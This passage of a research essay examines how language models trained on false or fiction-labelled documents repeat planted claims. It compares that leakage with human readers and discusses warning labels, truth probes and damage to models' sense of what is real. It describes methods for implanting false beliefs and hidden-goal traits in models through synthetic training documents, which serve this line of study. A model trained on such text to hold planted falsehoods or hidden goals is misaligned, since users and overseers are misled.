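Frame discounts need their own margin, perhaps 20 percentage points, and the researchers should compare them only if both people and the model clearly leak more than 20 points without the frame. This would exclude model B, whose 50% discount means very little. When a model is compared with the ideal reader, 5 points is a sensible limit on leakage under a specific, trustworthy label that marks a claim as false. The model fails if its whole interval is above 5 points and passes if the whole interval is below.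 A fiction label can't have a fixed limit because the right amount of leakage depends on what the reader believed beforehand.

In the invented results from the matched experiment, the model's net leakage under the false label was 70 points and the readers' was 7.5. The difference is 62.5 points, with an interval of about 52 to 73, so the model's leakage is unusually high. But the model was already 45 points above the readers under the irrelevant label, so most of the gap isn't due to how it handles false labels.

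The discounts isolate that part. The model's discount was between −10% and 25%, and the readers' was between about 63% and 87%. The gap between these ranges is 38 percentage points, so the label clearly helped the model less. The model also fails the ideal reader's test. The readers' result on that test is inconclusive because their interval, about 4 to 11 points, includes the limit of 5.

### Which published results support a verdict?

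We can't judge from the published results whether models' leakage is unusual by the human yardstick, because no experiment described here gave people and models the same texts under the same frame. Some of the results do let us judge it by the other two yardsticks.

| Result | Compared with people | Compared with the same model without the frame | Compared with an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
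| Warnings on documents, plausible claims | No verdict | Little or no benefit | Too high |
| Warnings on documents, egregious claims | No verdict | Some benefit, size unclear | No verdict |
| Instruction to pretend, in chats | No verdict | Nearly all leakage removed | Acceptable |
| Misleading posts about bushfires | No verdict | No frame to test | No label to test |

The first row is the strongest case for calling the models' behavior a mistake. Slocum and colleagues trained models on plausible falsehoods with and without a warning that identified them as false, and most of the leakage remained with the warning. This judgment is best supported for the technical claims and the older news events. For the latest events, the original model often favored the false version already, so net leakage was lower. The judgment also applies only to the number of documents they used, and a warning might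 help more with fewer.

However, the charts don't give a precise frame discount. With five claims in a category, the 95% interval for the average extends about 1.24 standard deviations either way. If the claims' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average would be uncertain by about 25 points either way. Comparing each claim's score with and without the warning would give a narrower range, since the researchers planted the same claims both ways.

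The bushfire experiment shows why the rule uses intervals. Tian and Rizoiu's models had a net leakage of about 39 points, 7 more than the students' in the first narrator experiment. But with only three training runs, the 95% interval around the models' average rate extends about 62 points either way and covers almost every possible rate. Even if the models and people had been given the same texts, we couldn't tell from these runs whether the models leaked much more or much less than people.

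Before attributing a high rate to how a model handles labels, researchers should also check whether training has weakened its ability to tell real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger measured this by asking models whether 24 real and 24 fictional things were real. The fictional things included famous ones, such as Hogwarts, and newly invented ones, such as the "Ondari River". The score was the average probability of "real" for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1. Models trained on documents about one false fact lost much of the original model's ability, while a model trained on many facts, each stated in a tag before the document, kept most of it. If a model's score fell just as far after training on unlabeled documents as on labeled ones, the cause would be the training, and a better label might not fix it.

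## Where does the human baseline stop being informative?

An experiment can give people and models the same passages, labels and questions, but it can't remove every difference between them. A model can be trained on 40,000 documents about one claim, which is more than any person would read. Training on false documents can also damage a model's answers on subjects the documents never mention, whereas reading a story about an ocean voyage doesn't make people worse at physics. Even a precise human rate only describes how often fiction leaks into readers' answers, and the same rate may not be acceptable in a chatbot.

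### A thousand hours of reading about cakes

The 40,000 documents that Slocum and colleagues used for each claim contain about 20 million word fragments, or roughly 15 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 1,000 hours to read them, or about six months of full-time work. In the runs with warnings, every document also had a warning at the top. Even 2,000 documents, the low end of the range in which models typically started to give the false answer, would take about 50 hours. A laboratory could conceivably pay people to read for that long, but they would probably start skipping the warnings, and they would come across ordinary recipes at home.

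Research on repetition is the nearest substitute. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before (the illusory truth effect). *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correction for signs of publication bias, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. General warnings that some statements were false made no clear difference, but explicit cues about particular statements did. The review also cites an experiment in which telling people that fact-checkers disputed a claim had little impact, while a plain "false" label eliminated the effect.

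That fits the debriefing study, in which people responded to being told that specific stories were false. But these experiments measure ratings of truth rather than answers on an open quiz, and participants have typically seen the repeated statements only once before. The results don't show whether the effect of repetition would level off after thousands of repetitions or eventually outweigh the label.

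Content moderators come closer to language models because they read false claims as part of their job reviewing posts for technology companies. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024) asked 199 moderators to rate how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were, then to judge the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. The moderators rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, judging accuracy instead of interest at the first viewing protected them against this effect of repetition for false headlines.

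These experiments measured the effect of one extra exposure, not of years of moderating. The only evidence on long-term effects comes from press interviews, cited by Lin and colleagues, in which former moderators said the material had gradually made them doubt aspects of the Holocaust. We can't tell from interviews how many moderators changed their minds or what else they were reading. Moderators also have to work out which posts are false, whereas the model's training documents were already labelled.

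Propaganda repeats its claims many times, but it presents them as true rather than labeling them as fiction, and a state broadcaster may also suppress corrections. Its effects on an audience would therefore be evidence about unlabeled documents. Long-running fiction is both repetitive and labeled, but it mostly repeats claims about its own world, which factual quizzes don't test. A hospital drama that showed the same useless treatment for years would be a better case, although its regular viewers would differ from other people in more than what they watched.

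The closest match may be a historian who studies phlogiston, a substance that many 18th-century chemists thought escaped from things as they burned. She can read thousands of pages by people who believed in it without starting to believe in it too. This suggests that a large amount of text needn't convince a reader who knows it is false. But the historian also knows modern chemistry, chose her subject and judges the claims as she reads, as the protected moderators did. Her example shows what is possible for a person but doesn't give us a rate to compare with a model's.

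### Damage to the model's sense of what is real

Net leakage counts only the claims that researchers plant. To look for wider damage, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, asked models whether named things were real or fictional. They began the model's answer with words such as "It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

Belief that a thing is real = P("real") ÷ (P("real") + P("fictional"))

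Sutradhar and Roger's separation scores, where 1 is perfect, come from a version of this test on a model with 8 billion weights. The single-fact column in the table shows the average score of 25 copies of the model, each trained on 10,000 documents about a different false fact.

| Measure | Original model | Trained on one false fact | Trained on about 1,000 facts, each stated in a tag |
|---|---|---|---|
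| Separation of known fiction from real things | 0.992 | 0.925 | 0.985 |
| Belief that known fiction is real | 0.002 | 0.063 | 0.009 |
| Separation of invented things from real things | 0.938 | 0.620 | 0.842 |
| Belief that invented things are real | 0.008 | 0.343 | 0.116 |

The original model separated known fiction, such as Hogwarts, from real things almost perfectly. After training on a single false fact, the models gave newly invented things, such as the Ondari River, a 34% chance of being real. The training had made them more likely to accept invented things as real, but no less confident about things that are real.

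The model trained with tags lost about 70% less of its ability to recognize invented things than the model trained without tags. Its 95% interval, 0.755 to 0.916, overlaps with the original model's, 0.848 to 0.995, so it may have lost very little. The tags may not explain all of the difference, because this model also trained on about 500 documents for each fact instead of 10,000, and its training included ordinary requests with the original model's answers.

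Nutter and colleagues found more damage in a larger model, Qwen3-14B. They trained copies of it on documents describing an AI system with an unusual trait, such as a hidden concern for animal welfare. On average, the separation between real and made-up things fell from 87 points to 31. The trained models gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1% before training.

When they instead trained copies on five false facts, one fact per copy, the separation fell less, from 87 points to 67. But the average score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 62% to 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Sutradhar and Roger found no clear drop on three tests of general ability, so this loss isn't inevitable. Still, a model could match the students' net leakage and be much worse at other tasks, and comparing it with the students on leakage alone wouldn't reveal this.

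The test forces a choice between two words, which may exaggerate how gullible a model would seem to its users. In another model, OLMo-3-32B, the same kind of training raised the belief that known fiction is real from 5% to 40% on this test. But when the model could answer freely, a judge found that it treated known fiction as real in only 2% of cases, the same as before training.

Learning something false doesn't seem to cause the damage alone. Nutter and colleagues also trained a model on the documents before the stage that turns it into a chat assistant. Its belief in the things made up in the documents was as strong as the other models', but its belief in unrelated made-up things was only 5 points higher than that of a model trained on ordinary text. They got part of this benefit with less compute by training the version of a model from before the chat stage and adding the change in its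 weights to the finished assistant. For the five false facts, this kept the separation at about 81 points and the science score at 58%.

Starting every document with a meaningless tag, as Slocum and colleagues did, also helped, roughly halving belief in both known fiction and made-up things. In a model with 284 billion weights, belief in known fiction rose only from 1.2% to 2.1%, and belief in made-up things from 6% to 15%. However, this model also accepted the planted material less fully, and the result comes from a single training run.

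Readers who took the same test before and after the ocean story would presumably do almost equally well both times. The debriefed readers of fake news even became harder to fool with stories they hadn't seen before. A developer would learn nothing from a near-perfect human score that the original model's score doesn't already show.

### Readings from inside the model

Truth probes give more evidence of side effects. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe estimated the probability that simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China", were true. The average gap between its estimates for true and false statements fell from 0.88 to 0.78 after training on the cake claim, and to 0.73 and 0.67 after training on two other false claims. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so some of the loss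 may come from training on an unusual kind of text, whether or not it is false. In a 3-billion-parameter version, training on false claims also shifted unrelated beliefs.

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten words that best matched a model's internal activity were words such as "false". The original model averaged 0.53 such words just after it read a false claim and 0.007 after a true one. A model trained on one false claim averaged 0.006 for that claim but 0.32 for other false claims. By this measure, the trained model no longer registered the planted claim as false but could still recognize other false claims.

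It would be useful to know whether a student who writes "the Atlantic" believes it or has a faint sense that something is wrong and writes it anyway. Psychologists can only ask her how confident she is, so there is no human range for judging whether a reading of 0.006 is unusual.

Internal measures also need checking against behavior, because they don't always agree with it or with each other. In the real-or-fictional test, Qwen3-14B became worse at telling the two apart mainly because it gave made-up things a higher chance of being real. When Nutter and colleagues applied probes to the same models, the change was mainly in real things, which fell from 76% to 60%, while made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. Sutradhar and Roger compared their readings with how often models defended a false claim after two challenges. The original model had the highest readings but defended the claim in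 only 0.6% of conversations, while the trained models did so in about half. In one trained model, the readings also didn't predict which claims it would defend.

### Why do models know that Hogwarts is fictional?

Ordinary models rarely treat Hogwarts as a real school, even though the novels describe it as one without a disclaimer on every page. Yet Slocum and colleagues' models accepted plausible claims from documents that did have disclaimers. If models can learn that a famous story is fiction, why did the warnings fail?

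Perhaps the difference is that many other texts discuss Hogwarts as fiction. Encyclopedias call it a fictional school, reviews discuss its author, and news stories include interviews with the actors who played its students. To predict the words in these texts, a model has to associate the name with fiction. The documents about cakes contained nothing similar, and using the warning would not have helped a model predict them.

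The experiments with tagged facts offer indirect support, because documents alone were not enough and Sutradhar and Roger had to add examples of how to answer without the tag. Texts that discuss Hogwarts as fiction might play a similar role by showing the model how people talk about the school outside the story.

If this explanation is right, a model's treatment of familiar fiction should also be more stable than its treatment of names it has never seen. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether true statements, such as that Surat is in India, were correct. Before the question, they put 100 statements about either familiar fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom, or newly made-up ones, such as Norminsk. The made-up places generally led models to withdraw more of their correct judgments,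 often over half. This suggests that models keep familiar fiction apart from their other knowledge, but it doesn't show how they learned to do so.

The real-or-fictional tests give weaker support than they first seem to. In Sutradhar and Roger's single-fact models, belief in known fiction rose by 6 points and belief in invented things by 34, but known fiction started much closer to zero. The gap is much smaller when measured as odds, which rose about 34-fold for known fiction and 65-fold for invented things. In OLMo-3-32B, belief in known fiction rose more than belief in invented things, by 35 points against 28, so familiarity seems to help in some models and not in others.

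Magic may also make Hogwarts easier to reject, but models don't need fiction to be implausible to reject it. Warnings helped Slocum and colleagues' models with egregious claims, and human readers repeat fewer errors from unrealistic stories. But the known fiction in Sutradhar and Roger's test included Sherlock Holmes, who lives in London and does nothing impossible. The original model's average belief across all 24 fictional things was 0.002, so it can't have given Holmes more than about a 6% chance of being real, even if it gave every other one a zero.

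Timing might matter too, since models learn about Hogwarts before they become chat assistants. Nutter and colleagues tried early training, and their results suggest that timing affects how much training damages unrelated beliefs. But the model still treated the things the documents had invented as real, so early training alone wouldn't explain why a model treats Hogwarts as fictional.

The comparison may also be misleading, because knowing that Hogwarts is fictional is no evidence that a model resists leakage. Whether Hogwarts exists is a question about something the story invented, while the oven temperature is a claim about real cakes. The students in the story experiments knew that the characters were fictional and still repeated what those characters said about the ocean. A model might likewise know that Sherlock Holmes never lived and still repeat a mistake about London from one of the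 stories.

A laboratory could test the leading explanation by writing a novel that contains errors about the real world. One group of models would train on 10,000 extracts labeled as fiction, and another on 5,000 of those extracts and 5,000 reviews, encyclopedia entries and interviews with the author. A third group would train on the same 5,000 extracts and 5,000 unrelated documents, to show how much of any improvement came from training on less of the novel. None of the reviews should correct the errors, or the models could learn the right answers from them. If training on documents that discuss the novel as fiction made models less likely to treat its characters as real but no less likely to repeat its errors, the Hogwarts puzzle would have little to do with leakage.

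### Is the human rate a fair standard for a model?

The acceptable rate of leakage depends on how many people rely on the answer, how much harm an error does and how likely someone is to catch it, and an experiment on students measures none of these. A student who writes "the Atlantic" loses a mark, and a classmate may correct her, but a popular chatbot can give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks. If a million people ask it how hot to set the oven, a net leakage of 5 points means 50,000 extra wrong answers, even though 5 points is far below the rate in most of the story experiments. For a drug dose, even a tenth of that rate would be too high.

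We hold reference works to a higher standard than their readers. Nobody would excuse an encyclopedia for copying a third of the errors in a novel on the grounds that undergraduates do the same. If people use a model as they would use an encyclopedia, its developer can't defend the model's mistakes by showing that people make them too.

The best argument for keeping the human rate is that it helps find the cause of a problem. Someone who learns from text can't check everything, so they have to take some of it on trust. If people and models both repeat plausible errors from unlabeled text, some leakage may be a general result of learning this way. The developer might then do better to correct the training texts than to look for a fault in the model.

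People seem to heed explicit labels that mark a claim as false, at least for a few exposures, so it must be possible to learn from text and still heed the labels. A model that ignores them after equally few exposures probably has a problem that better training could fix. The argument is weaker at 40,000 documents because no human experiment has used nearly that many, although an ideal reader would still reject the claim.

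People and models can also repeat errors from fiction at similar rates for different reasons. A reader may have forgotten where she read the error, while a model may never have been rewarded in training for using the label that marks a text as fiction. Similar rates therefore wouldn't show that the errors have the same cause, or that what helps readers would help the model. To find the cause, researchers would still have to vary the label, the amount of fiction or the surrounding texts, and see which of these changes the model's answers.

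The human rate is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate than what to release. A developer whose model matches the students' net leakage of 32 points has learned that the model is no worse than a person who reads one story, but that is almost certainly not good enough for a system that gives medical advice.
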